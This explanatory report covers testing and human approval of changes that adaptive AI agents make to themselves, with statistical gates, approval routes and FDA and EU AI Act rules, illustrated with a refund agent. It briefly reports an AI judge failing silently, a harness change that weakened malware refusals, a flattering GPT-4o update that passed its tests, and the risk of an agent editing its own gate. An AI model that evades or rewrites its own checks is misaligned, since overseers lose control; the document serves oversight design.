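The agents proposed 2,306 rules and the gate kept 1,244. Replay led to 383 of the rejections. In 172 of these, the rule hadn't fixed the problem it was written for. In the other 211, or 55%, the rule had improved that problem but made something else worse. A system that checked only whether the original problem had improved would have kept all 211.

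The true number of damaging rules could be higher or lower. The gate probably missed a lot of damage because each test had at most two protected sessions. But agents also vary from run to run, so some rejections may have been accidental. Tayebati and colleagues didn't measure how often a second replay would give the same verdict. If an unchanged agent had a 10% chance of a drop large enough to trigger rejection in any one session, replaying five sessions would lead to an accidental rejection about 41% of the time ($1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$).

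Agents with the full system scored higher than agents without it in all 16 comparisons, but the gains were small, and only two of the 95% intervals excluded zero. On the app tasks, GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. On retail service, Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 0.669 to 0.701. These gains come from the whole system, including the rules themselves. The researchers never ran a version that kept every proposed rule without testing it, so the gate's contribution is unknown. The learning process also ran only once in each setting, and an early rule can affect which rules the agent writes later.

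The system cost 1.72 times as much to run as the ordinary agents and took 1.7 to 7 times as long, mainly because the agent waited for its evaluation after every turn. The shop could avoid most of the delay by evaluating the day's conversations overnight, though its agent would then repeat a mistake until the next morning.

Replay isn't always possible. For the command-line tasks, each replay would have meant rebuilding a whole computing environment, so the gate used a weaker test. It left the new rule in force for three more sessions and kept it if the original failure stopped or became at least 5 percentage points less frequent. This forward trial has no protected cases, so it can't detect damage elsewhere. If there was no record of how often the failure had occurred before, the gate set the earlier rate to 100%. A rule then failed only if the problem came back in all three sessions. A useless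 rule aimed at a problem that occurs in half of all sessions would pass $1 - 0.5^3 = 87.5\%$ of the time. All four command-line runs used this test, and none rejected any rules.

The refund agent would have the same difficulty with changes to how it talks to customers. A stored conversation can't show how a customer would have replied to different words.

### The cost of strict gates on noisy tests

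Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, measured the noise by rerunning an unchanged agent on customer-service tasks it had solved in every attempt. This time, the agent failed at least once on 25.9% of them. A gate that rejected any candidate with a single new failure would therefore have rejected the unchanged agent.

Changes that their own gate accepted broke only 9.5% of such tasks. But the gate had used the same tasks to decide what to accept, so some of the changes probably passed by luck, and the low rate does not show that the changes made the agent steadier.

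The gate used only 10 to 14 tasks, and none of its 18 rejections was based on clear evidence of harm, since every confidence interval included zero. In a further run, Yu and colleagues kept every change that repaired the failure that prompted it, regardless of the gate's result on other tasks. The gate would have rejected two of the three changes. On 86 new tasks, all three resulting versions scored 14.5 to 18 points higher than the starting version. This is the best evidence against strict gates, but it comes from three changes in a single run, and those changes still had to pass a test of the repair itself.

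Wang and colleagues found a similar drawback when they applied a stricter gate to the candidates from their 16 runs. The stricter gate required a higher average score and an average regression of at most 0.05. The original rules kept the best candidate in 15 runs, and the stricter gate kept it in six. This is partly because the original rules kept more candidates overall, which made them more likely to keep the best one by chance.

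A developer can at least estimate how often a gate will be wrong. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) estimates this for a gate that runs each task eight times and keeps any candidate that scores higher than the current version. The difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 1.2 points from chance alone. A candidate that truly raises the score by 1 point passes 81% of the time, and one that truly lowers it by 1.5 points passes 10%. By the same reasoning, a candidate with no effect passes about half the time. The shop could make similar estimates by repeatedly testing an identical copy of its current agent against the original and counting how often the copy passes.

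### A condition that guarantees improvement

How much damage to accept depends on what the change gains elsewhere. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, derive a condition under which the gain must outweigh the damage. Suppose every request earns a reward between 0 and 1, and let $J(A)$ be agent $A$'s average reward over all users' requests. $Z$ is the share of requests on which the current agent $A$ fails. $L$ is what the candidate $A'$ gains on those requests, averaged over all requests. On the requests that $A$ handles successfully, rewards change by at most $\delta$ on average, counting both rises and falls. (A request on which the agent sometimes fails counts partly in each group.) Then

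$$J(A') - J(A) \ge L - (1-Z)\,\delta,$$

so the candidate is certain to be an improvement if $L > (1-Z)\,\delta$.

If the refund agent fails on 20% of requests and a change raises the average reward on those by 0.3, then $L = 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the loss on the other requests is at most $0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.04$, which leaves a gain of at least 0.02. If the agent fails on only 5% of requests, the same change gives $L = 0.015$ against a possible loss of 0.0475, so a gain is no longer guaranteed. The change might still be good, because $\delta$ counts improvements on the successful requests as losses. But the less often an agent fails, the smaller $\delta$ must be for the same improvement on failed requests to guarantee a gain.

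In practice the shop has only estimates of these quantities, so the main theorem adds margins of error. The gate requires an estimated $L$ of at least $\tau$, an estimated average change of at most $\delta$, and

$$\Delta = \tau - \varepsilon_L - (1 - \hat{Z} + \varepsilon_Z)(\delta + \varepsilon_D) > 0,$$

where $\hat{Z}$ is the estimated failure rate and $\varepsilon_L$, $\varepsilon_Z$ and $\varepsilon_D$ bound the errors in the three estimates. The probability that the gate adopts a candidate whose true gain is below $\Delta$ is then at most $\beta$. The value of $\beta$ is the combined chance that one of the error bounds fails, and a developer who wants a smaller one needs more test data or wider margins.

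The theorem depends on several assumptions. The mix of requests must not depend on the agent, but at the shop it may, because news of a lenient agent could attract dishonest claims. The test cases must be separate from the ones that led to the change. The gate must also run both versions afresh on these test cases instead of comparing the candidate's results with the old failures. Some of those failures were due to bad luck, so even the unchanged agent would do better on those cases the second time. After each adoption, the shop has to collect new reference cases, since the old ones describe the previous version's failures.

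Even then the guarantee covers only the average reward. A small group of customers could be treated much worse while the average rises. The reward must also measure what the shop cares about. If the reward can differ from the true value of an outcome by up to $e$, the guaranteed gain shrinks by $2e$, so an error of 0.01 would cancel the gain of 0.02 in the example.

A gate this cautious accepts few changes. Cai and colleagues generated 288 candidate outputs for an agent that solves data-science programming problems. In repeated tests on separate problems, about a third appeared to meet the target for improvement and limited disturbance. The gate, which had 48 validation problems for each group of candidates, accepted two. It rejected one candidate with an estimated gain of 0.146 because the lower end of the interval was 0.038, below the required gain of 0.05. Later runs supported that candidate.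 Confirming a further gain also takes more test runs as the agent improves. In the worst case, the number of runs rises at least in inverse proportion to the distance from a perfect score.

### Testing hundreds of candidates

The error rates above apply to one test of one candidate, and an agent that learns every day may propose hundreds. A gate that requires a 95% interval to lie above zero passes about 2.5% of candidates that have no effect. If 200 useless candidates go through it independently, the expected number of passes is

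$$200 \times 0.025 = 5,$$

and the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.975^{200} \approx 99.4\%$. The shop would have about five changes with convincing test results and no value. The problem gets worse if the agent uses earlier verdicts to design later candidates, because it can then adapt to the peculiarities of the test cases, and the 2.5% rate no longer holds.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) reports a test without any correction, in which small Qwen2.5 models repeatedly revised their own prompts and kept every revision that scored higher on the same 40 maths problems. When no large improvement was available, they kept an average of 13 to 21 revisions per run, and 72% to 100% of these brought no gain on new problems. The smallest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 points. The larger two lost less or nothing, so the usual result was a prompt that kept changing without improving.

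Several remedies exist, and they differ in cost.

| Remedy | Expected passes among 200 useless candidates | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | |
| More test cases, same 2.5% standard | 5 | Each test costs more, though smaller real gains become visible |
| Bonferroni correction: divide a 5% error rate by 200 | 0.05 | Small real gains rarely pass |
| Second test on fresh cases for those that pass | 0.125 | Needs new cases with known outcomes |

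The Bonferroni correction requires the developer to know the number of candidates in advance. A variant called alpha-spending gives each new candidate a share of a fixed total error rate, but the shares become very small when a run has many candidates. Other methods limit the expected proportion of admissions that are false. The version ZayxShawn tried was so cautious at its strictest setting that it missed a large, real improvement.

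ZayxShawn's own test works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and counts only the problems that exactly one of the two versions gets right. The stake grows by half when that version is the candidate and halves when it is the current version. The gate admits the candidate once the stake reaches 20, for example after eight straight wins, or ten wins and one loss. If the candidate is no better than the current version, these bets are at best fair, and fair bets have at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning 1 into 20. The developer can therefore stop as soon as the stake reaches 20, or add more cases if it hasn't, without raising the chance of admitting such a candidate above 5%.

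In experiments with one real improvement among useless revisions, this test accepted only the real improvement and used about 18% fewer test problems than the rule of keeping every revision that scores higher. When the real improvement was smaller, the test captured somewhat less of the gain. The experiments covered only prompt changes to models of up to 3 billion parameters.

The 5% limit also applies to each candidate separately, so 200 useless candidates could produce up to ten false admissions on average. To hold the whole run to 5%, the stake would have to reach 4,000, which takes 21 wins in a row. A candidate that is only modestly better would hardly ever reach that stake with 40 problems.

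For the shop, a second test on fresh cases is probably the most practical remedy, since new requests arrive every day. The shop can screen candidate changes on old cases and save the new cases for the few that pass. The new cases need final outcomes, so a change to how the agent handles broken items may have to wait two weeks for the warehouse inspections. The shop also has to log every rejected candidate. Five accepted changes are good evidence of progress if the agent proposed ten, but chance alone would produce about five if it proposed 200.

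## Choosing which changes need a person's approval

A gate tests for harms that somebody has anticipated. A manager can object to a change for other reasons, but has time to consider only a few changes properly. If the refund agent proposes 200 changes a month, the shop has to decide which ones a manager must review before they take effect, which an employee can check afterward, and which the agent may never make.

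### Five criteria

1. **What changes?** A manager can read a memory or a rule, but not a set of weights.
2. **How many later actions does it affect?** A note about one customer affects a few requests a year. A rule about late parcels affects 300 a day.
3. **Does it widen the agent's permissions?** If so, the agent can do things that no past case covers.
4. **Can the shop reverse its effects?** This includes what the agent did while the change was in force.
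5. **Would an automatic test detect the likely harm?**

The shop shouldn't combine the answers into one score, because a good answer to one question doesn't make up for a bad answer to another. Wang and Qi (2026) make this argument about the last two criteria in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*. They work at the software company Uniphore, on a platform that finds failures in agents' records and repairs the agents automatically. Under their rule, a change can go live without a person's approval only if the platform has kept the old version and has measured the reliability of its automatic checker. If either condition is unmet or unknown, a person decides. Even a good checker makes mistakes, and they would be permanent if nobody could undo the change. If changes are easy to undo but the checker is bad, the agent would keep changing without improving.

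They measure a checker's strength by its correlation with a trusted reference:

$$\sigma = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

$TP$ and $TN$ count the attempts that the checker correctly passed and correctly failed, while $FP$ and $FN$ count those it wrongly passed and wrongly failed. On 80 attempts at airline-service tasks, an AI judge correctly passed 30, correctly failed 38, wrongly passed 4 and wrongly failed 8, which gives $\sigma \approx 0.70$. A checker that passes everything scores 0, even if 95% of the work is good and it is therefore right 95% of the time.

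Measuring matters because a broken checker can appear to work. On the Uniphore platform, an AI judge scored training data and was supposed to lower the score if a few tasks dominated. In the deployed setting it returned 0.250 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the data were, and reported no error. The same failure appeared in 9 of the 37 configurations that Wang and Qi compared. An easy way to detect it is to remove the property that the judge should be measuring and see whether the score changes. The shop could delete the delivery dates from some test cases and check whether its judge still gives the same verdicts on late parcels.

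Reversing a change means both restoring the agent and repairing what it did. When Wang and Qi restored a saved copy of an agent's instructions, its behaviour returned to normal. When they had no saved copy and a model had to write the reversal, the share of tasks with the original outcome remained 16 percentage points below what chance variation would explain. The changes also altered the outcomes of 17% of tasks while they were in force, again beyond chance, and restoring the instructions does not repair those outcomes. These figures come from a few edits on one benchmark, so the shop's figures could be quite different.

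Restoring the agent can also take more than replacing one file. Wei and colleagues note that recovery has to cover any skills, memories and caches that came from the bad change. They add that restoring a robot's software can't reverse an injury, and the refund agent's payments are only somewhat easier to recover.

### Routes for five changes

A change can take one of four routes. An *automatic* change takes effect as soon as it passes the gate. A change under *sampled review* also takes effect at once, but an employee examines a random share of such changes. A change that needs *prior approval* waits until a person approves it. The agent can't make a *forbidden* change, though it can ask the staff to make it.

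| Change to the refund agent | Requests affected | Wider permissions? | Reversible? | Can tests detect the harm? | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored preference: "reply in French" | One customer's | No | Yes | Mostly | Automatic |
| New skill: asking for photos of broken items | All claims for broken items | No | Mostly | Partly | Sampled review |
| Revised rule: refund parcels five days late | All late parcels | No, but it permits more refunds | The rule, but not the payments | Only with cases labelled under the new policy | Prior approval |
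| Access to a new payment tool | Possibly all refunds | Yes | The access, but not the payments | Not for unfamiliar uses | Forbidden |
| Weight update | All | No, but it may weaken refusals | If the shop saved the old weights | Partly, as side effects can appear anywhere | Prior approval |

These routes are judgements that follow from the criteria, and another business could reasonably choose differently.

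**Stored preferences.** Some preferences can do more harm than a choice of language. *EvoAgent* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for foreign-trade companies that adds a fact to a user's profile directly only if the user has stated it. If the assistant infers something from repeated behaviour, it shows the user a suggestion and waits for confirmation. Similarly, the refund agent could store "reply in French" automatically when the customer asks for it, but ask the customer before storing "prefers refunds to replacements" if it inferred this from three past cases. For memories that apply to every customer, the shop could use *memorywire* (2026), a common format for memory operations that shows a reviewer how the proposed memory compares with the current one before the system saves it.

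Published advice conflicts on whether a person should approve new skills. Wang and Qi's platform lets edits to skills run unattended if the checker is strong enough. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) recommends moving a new skill from an isolated test environment to a staging environment, and then into the production library only with a person's approval. Sampled review is a reasonable compromise for skills that can't move money, though it usually misses isolated faults and is better at finding repeated ones. If an employee reads one new skill in five, the chance of reading a single bad skill is 20%, but if the agent makes the same mistake in ten skills, the chance of reading at least one of them is $1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$.

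Whether a change needs approval should depend on what it does, whatever kind of file it is in. A skill that issues a refund whenever a parcel is five days late is a refund rule written as code, so it needs prior approval. The shop can catch such cases by sending a manager every skill that calls the refund function, and it shouldn't let the agent classify its own changes.

A test can measure how many more refunds a new rule would grant, but a manager has to decide whether the shop should be that generous.

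**Payment tools.** Staff can install a new payment tool after reviewing it as they would any other software, but the agent shouldn't be able to install it. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026) describes a similar limit on a personal assistant, whose updates can change named blocks of its instructions but not its tools, program code, authentication or owner. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that agents in case studies from Singapore's framework for agents also can't take the highest-risk actions at all. The shop should also prevent the agent from changing the gate, the spending limits or the approval rules, because an agent that could edit those could approve all its other changes.

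### Three places for human authority

People can write the goals and tests, approve each change, or review changes in batches afterwards.

The best argument for having people write the goals and tests is that there can be too many changes for a person to review one by one. In Akhtyamov's credit-screening simulation, the gate checked 7,449 candidate changes against standards that people had written in advance. At five minutes each, a person would need about 620 hours to read them, and would probably be less careful by the end.

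In OpenETA, the robot-control system, developers also set the limits on change by fixing the contracts for the tools and safety checks. The model can propose new guidance for itself, but it can't redefine a tool, skip a safety check or store coordinates from an earlier scene. The software around the model decides whether to keep each proposal, with no person involved. It checks the proposal against the contracts, has it reviewed in a context separate from the one that produced it, replays the original task and compares results on new tasks.

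No proposal passed all four tests, so the experiments show that the design can block bad changes but not that it would accept good ones. Chen, Huai and colleagues observe that most proposals left the underlying perception and control tools unchanged. The model had no permission to change those tools, so the rule that kept the robot safe may also have prevented the repairs it needed.

A person who approves each change can notice a problem that nobody wrote a test for, and can decide whether an improvement is worth what it makes worse. In *AskALCF*, Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant of the same name that answers questions from people who use the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. It often asked for clarification when it already had enough information, so the researchers tested a change to its instructions on 288 questions drawn from real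 use. With Claude Opus 4.8, the number of clarifying questions fell from 128 to 101, but the number of necessary questions the assistant failed to ask rose from 4 to 9. A test can count both effects, but somebody who knows the users has to decide whether a wrong answer about a supercomputer is worse than several unnecessary questions. Jiang and colleagues leave that decision to the laboratory's experts.

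Experts control every change that reaches AskALCF's users. An AI system can draft a new documentation page, but its account can't publish it, so the page's designated owner has to approve it. No page produced this way has reached the live assistant yet.

The better results came from changing the part of the system that diagnoses why an answer failed. Researchers tested 12 changes against experts' diagnoses and accepted three. Agreement with the experts rose from 108 to 123 of 150 cases. On the 52 of those cases held back for evaluation, it rose from 35 to 40. Across 2,174 answers, the share whose outcome the system couldn't explain fell from 41.4% to 14.2%. But people proposed these changes as well as judging them, so the results support careful testing by experts more than they support having people approve an agent's own proposals.

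EvoAgent has the user approve skills. The agent can read its skills and propose new ones, but it can't write them. The user sees every file in the proposal, and the system saves exactly the version the user saw, since approval means little if the agent can alter the file afterwards. The system refuses the update if the skill has changed in the meantime, and it keeps one earlier version so the user can undo the change. In an earlier release, only the user interface enforced the confirmation.

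Zhang and colleagues wrote 55 software tests of this mechanism, all of which pass, but they didn't measure whether users reject bad skills. They report that GPT-5.2 scored about 28% higher with EvoAgent than without it. That result comes from a single run of an earlier version, with GPT-5.2 as the judge, and doesn't measure the effect of the approval step.

A person can also decide when to stop revising an agent. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) describes an agent for TaoLive's digital avatars. An AI system diagnoses the agent's failures and proposes edits, and a developer confirms the plan and decides what to keep. The first revision raised accuracy from 82.40 to 92.13 but lowered effectiveness to 84.16. The second brought both above 92. Two further revisions added rules for rare cases and made one or both scores worse, so the developers kept the second revision.

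*HarnessX* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that revises agents' harnesses automatically and can require a person's approval for edits above a chosen level of risk, but the experiments didn't use this feature. Akhtyamov also left human approval out of the simulation. None of these studies compares the same agent with and without approval, so they can't show how much harm approval prevents.

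**Reviewing batches afterwards.** Reviewers can see some harm only by looking at several changes together. In one HarnessX experiment, on customer service for a telecoms company, the system made five similar edits in a row. Each passed a check that the system could still do every task it had solved before. After a sixth edit, performance fell by 14 points. The researchers concluded that the earlier edits had done damage too small for the check to detect.

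The scoring made this decline easy to miss. The agent had two attempts at each task and needed only one success to pass. If an edit lowered the chance of success on a task from 90% to 60% per attempt, the agent would still pass $1 - 0.4^2 = 84\%$ of the time. A person who approved the edits one by one might also have accepted all five. A reviewer who compared the fifth version with the original, using more attempts per task, would have been more likely to notice the decline.

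Batch review also doesn't delay useful changes. But customers feel the effects before the review, so it suits the shop's skills for collecting photos much better than its refund rules. The shop should occasionally compare the current agent with the version from several months earlier, even if a manager approved the changes individually.

### Should deployed agents update their weights without approval?

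Akhtyamov argues that an institution should let an agent change only its harness. Financial supervisors expect every change to have a cause, a test result, an approver and a way to reverse it. An edit to the harness can easily have all four, but nobody can divide a weight update into named changes. Roitman similarly advises treating an agent's changes to its own weights as out of scope for production systems.

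The main objection to this restriction is that it limits what an agent can learn. HarnessX describes a "scaffolding ceiling", reached when the harness provides the right tools and information but a weak model can't use them. Further edits to the harness then won't help. Training the model as well added 4.7% to the gains from changing only the harness, on two benchmarks. *SIA* (2026) lets an AI agent choose between rewriting the harness and retraining the model. Akhtyamov accepts the restriction's limits. If the underlying model can't do a task, engineers have to solve the problem outside the adaptation loop.

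The 4.7% is weak evidence of a large benefit, since the researchers measured it on the same tasks they had used to improve the system. More importantly, the objection is a reason to change the weights, but not to change them without approval. The shop can retrain its agent on a month of refund cases, test the new version and have a manager decide whether to release it. This slows updates somewhat, but the agent still learns most of what it could have. Speed matters more to a company like Cursor, whose five-hour cycle could produce more than 30 versions a week. A person could hardly study each one, so such a company would need a pre-approved range.

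The argument from reviewability has weaknesses too. People can read a harness edit without being able to predict its effects. AFlow's final workflow looked harmless, yet it made the agent refuse far fewer requests for malware. A fixed harness doesn't guarantee fixed behaviour either, because the company that hosts the model may update the model. Akhtyamov acknowledges that the design doesn't prevent this.

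Wang and Qi take a middle position. They accept that a saved copy makes a weight update reversible, but their platform still requires a person's approval because its checker for such updates is the kind of AI judge that failed silently. Under their rule, weight updates could run unattended once a strong enough checker exists. They didn't test this, because all their controlled experiments changed instructions.

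For now, prior approval seems right for the refund agent's weight updates. A weight update affects every request, and a safety test can miss most of the damage if it covers the wrong behaviour, as the Absolute Zero experiments showed. Approval is needed perhaps once a month, so it adds little work. The manager should ask what data and rewards the training used, which behaviours the tests covered, and whether anyone who tried the new version had doubts. Approval helps only if such doubts can stop a release, as the GPT-4o update showed.

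### Relaxing approval as evidence accumulates

The 2026 Singapore Consensus uses the term "graduated autonomy" for loosening approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. Developers would base each increase in autonomy on data about the agent's performance, instead of setting a fixed level in advance. People should also supervise an action more closely if it is riskier or can't be reversed.

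Since an adaptive agent's record comes partly from earlier versions, the shop should extend the agent's autonomy one kind of change at a time. Suppose a manager has approved 60 changes to how the agent words its replies, and the shop has followed up on each one and found no harm. The shop could then stop requiring prior approval for such changes and review a sample of them instead, and require approval again if it finds a problem in a sample. The shop should restart the record after a weight update, because a different model is then proposing the changes.

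Sixty harmless changes are still limited evidence. If 5% of such changes were harmful, the chance of seeing none in 60 would be $0.95^{60} \approx 4.6\%$, so the shop can rule out a rate much above 5% but not one of 2% or 3%. That uncertainty may be acceptable for changes to wording. For refund rules, the shop might want to rule out a rate above 1%, which would take about 300 changes, all harmless. At two new rules a month, that would take more than 12 years, so in practice a manager will always have to approve changes to refund rules.

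## Approving a range of changes in advance: medical, financial and EU rules

A manager who has to approve every change to the refund rules can save time by approving a range of changes in advance. Approving each change separately is also slow for regulators. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised 168 medical devices with machine learning in 2024, and the median review took 162 days (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*). A manufacturer that wants to improve its software every month can't wait that long for each version.

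### The FDA's change control plans

Under a US law of December 2022, a manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with its device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes described in it without a new application. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely impact. The guidance also covers labelling and when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). An earlier version, from December 2024, describes the same three parts in detail.

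The first part lists the planned modifications. In the 2024 text, the FDA recommends including a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Examples are retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of scanner, and improving results for a group of patients for whom there was too little data before. The manufacturer also states how often updates will come, whether every hospital gets the same one, and whether a person or the software itself installs them. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates and suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for them. All changes must stay within the device's intended use.

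The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. The manufacturer has to fix the pass mark in advance and keep the test data separate from the training data. It should also compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. The comparison with the original limits gradual decline. Suppose the protocol lets a version score at most $m$ points lower than the one it is compared with. If $s_0$ is the original score, the only guarantee after $n$ updates is

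$$s_n \ge s_0 - nm \quad \text{(previous version only)}, \qquad s_n \ge s_0 - m \quad \text{(original as well)}.$$

With $m = 2$, ten updates could cost 20 points under the first rule but only 2 under the second.

If a version fails its test, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the change. It may repeat the test if it finds that the failure had nothing to do with the plan. A repeat is reasonable when a test computer breaks down, but a manufacturer that looked for such an explanation after every failure would eventually pass a bad version by luck.

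The third part, the impact assessment, compares the benefits and risks of each change separately, including the risk of bias, and then describes how the changes affect one another and their combined effects.

The FDA's hypothetical examples show how strictly it reads a plan. In one, a manufacturer has permission to retrain a patient monitor so that it gives fewer false alarms without missing many more emergencies. The retrained model turns out to predict emergencies before they begin. The manufacturer can't advertise this without a new submission, because the plan had no method for testing predictions. In another, a manufacturer changes software that recommends ventilator settings exactly as planned, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. That also requires a new submission. Changing the plan itself generally requires one as well,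 and a manufacturer that departs from its plan risks seizure of the device or a court injunction.

### Fibresolve

Fibresolve, from the US company IMVARIA, analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a change control plan, and IMVARIA developed the second version under that plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), a study partly by IMVARIA staff, reports on this second version.

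The first version used only the scan. In one planned change, the company added a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the software uses the first version. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity is the share of those 83 that the software identified, and specificity is the share of the other 217 that it correctly ruled out.

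| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The protocol required the new version to be at most 10 points worse than the first on either measure, allowing for statistical uncertainty. Version 2 passed easily, but it wasn't clearly better than the first. The two versions disagreed on only ten patients, and the published rates imply that version 2 was right about eight of them.

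A margin of 10 points is generous when the first version finds only 41% of patients with the disease. With an interval of the same width, a version that found 5 points fewer would also have passed. IMVARIA also tested the update on the patients whose scans had supported the original authorisation. Using the same patients makes the comparison fair, but the company would need new ones if it tested many versions.

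### How often manufacturers use the plans

Of the 168 devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, Almarie and colleagues found a plan in the public summaries of 28, or 16.7%. Fifteen of these were in radiology. The FDA didn't finalise its guidance until December of that year, so low use isn't surprising. But RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports that a later study of devices from 2023 to 2025 also found that most manufacturers did not use such plans. Almarie and colleagues suspect that manufacturers are unsure how to put them into practice. Some may not know what they will want to change. The counts don't show whether devices with plans were safer or better than the rest.

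### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a similar mechanism for high-risk systems, which include software used to assess creditworthiness. Before selling such a system, the provider must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. A new assessment is required after a *substantial modification*, which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

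Akhtyamov explains that under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a change to a system that keeps learning is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. A lender could therefore retrain its credit model every month without a new assessment if the documentation describes the retraining and its expected effect on performance. If the documentation doesn't mention retraining and the new model is less accurate than the Act requires, the same update is a substantial modification.

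A medical manufacturer needs the FDA to agree to its plan, but under the EU AI Act the provider of a credit-scoring system carries out the conformity assessment itself. The provider can therefore set its own range of permitted changes, and an authority may not examine that range until the system is in use. The Act is also less clear about who is responsible when an agent changes itself. A business that substantially modifies a high-risk system it has bought takes on the provider's duties, but an agent may go beyond its documented range without anyone at the business deciding that it should.

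A provider that determines a change in advance still has its other duties. Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that keep learning to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The lender that sees repayments only from the people it accepts faces this risk. Akhtyamov's design for credit screening meets several of the Act's requirements on paper, but it has no way to detect bias, and no supervisor has reviewed it.

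Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They need to understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, avoid trusting it too much, and be able to override or stop it. The article doesn't require a person to approve each update. But an update may change the system's limits without employees realizing it, so each one should come with a note on what has changed. The FDA makes a similar recommendation for the labels of medical devices.

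These duties don't apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the Council of the EU approved in June 2026, postponed them. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the new start date as 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Akhtyamov gives the earlier date for credit scoring. The refund agent is probably not high-risk, because refunds are not among the uses that the Act lists. That could change if the shop let the agent decide which customers may pay in instalments.

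### The US banking guidance

US banks have no comparable rules for agents. On 17 April 2026, banking regulators replaced SR 11-7, their guidance on the risks of relying on models, with SR 26-2. Akhtyamov reports that the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. The regulators announced that they would ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents, but when Akhtyamov wrote, they had not published a template for controlling changes to agents. A bank that deploys an adaptive agent therefore has to design its own controls without knowing what examiners will accept. The exclusion does not exempt banks from other laws, such as the ban on discrimination in lending.

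### Why open-ended agents fit poorly

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act assumes a system whose boundaries are clear when it goes into use and whose risks stay fairly stable. Fibresolve is such a system. It gives one yes-or-no answer per scan, so two error rates describe most of what an update can change. An agent that talks to customers, reads their files and pays them can fail in far more ways, and a plan can set pass marks only for failures someone has thought to measure. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o passed the required tests because none of them measured flattery.

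An agent's results also depend heavily on its surroundings. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. After a poor first attempt, an improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Under a plan that relied on tests in Anthropic's offices, the system would have been approved for use at the *Journal*. The FDA recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the training data, and the same precaution makes sense for agents.

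The hardest problem is how wide to make the range. If the refund agent may only move a limit between four and seven days, the range contains four rules, and the shop can test all of them before the manager approves anything. If the agent may write any rule of up to 30 words, nobody can list them all. The manager is then approving the gate instead of the individual rules, and has to trust it with rules that no one has thought of.

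A narrow range of permitted changes is easier to assess but can exclude the right one. In Akhtyamov's credit-screening simulation, one version of the system could only adjust the ownership threshold and choose which kinds of link counted. When a new rule required multiplying stakes along a chain of companies, this version proposed 1,890 changes and the gate rejected them all. The full system could recover because a person had already added a calculation of effective stakes to its range. Developers of real systems won't always know which calculation to add.

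Even a fixed range can contain very harmful changes. When the simulated system had no gate, all the harmful changes it kept came from the same list of permitted edits. A plan therefore needs both a defined range and a test for each change within it. The FDA accepts that more thorough testing can justify a broader range, but for an agent that writes its own rules, no one has yet shown how much testing is enough.

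### A range for the refund agent

The shop could write a plan with the FDA's three parts. Suppose the manager has already approved refunds for parcels that are at least five days late. The planned changes and their tests might be:

| Planned change | Range | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Days late before the agent offers a refund | 4 to 7 | Replay 1,000 past cases, labelled for the new limit, with no more regressions than the agent's usual random errors explain |
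| Photos the agent requests of a broken item | 1 to 3 | Trial on 5% of claims, judged after the warehouse has inspected the returns |
| Wording of replies | Any wording that states the refund policy correctly | An AI judge checks 200 replies, and an employee checks 20 of them |

The first two ranges are numbers, so ordinary software can enforce them. The third is open-ended, and the shop should include it only because bad wording does little harm and is easy to correct. The photo setting needs a live trial because honest customers might give up if the agent asked for more pictures. Everything else stays outside the plan, including spending limits, payment tools, model weights and the gate.

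The impact assessment should estimate the most the shop could lose before anyone notices. If 40 customers a day complain about parcels that are exactly four days late, and the average refund is €30, lowering the limit to four days costs up to €1,200 a day. That estimate could be too low if word spreads and more people complain. The payment system could therefore cap these extra refunds at €1,500 a day. If an employee reviews them every week, the loss before the first review is at most

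$$7 \times €1{,}500 = €10{,}500.$$

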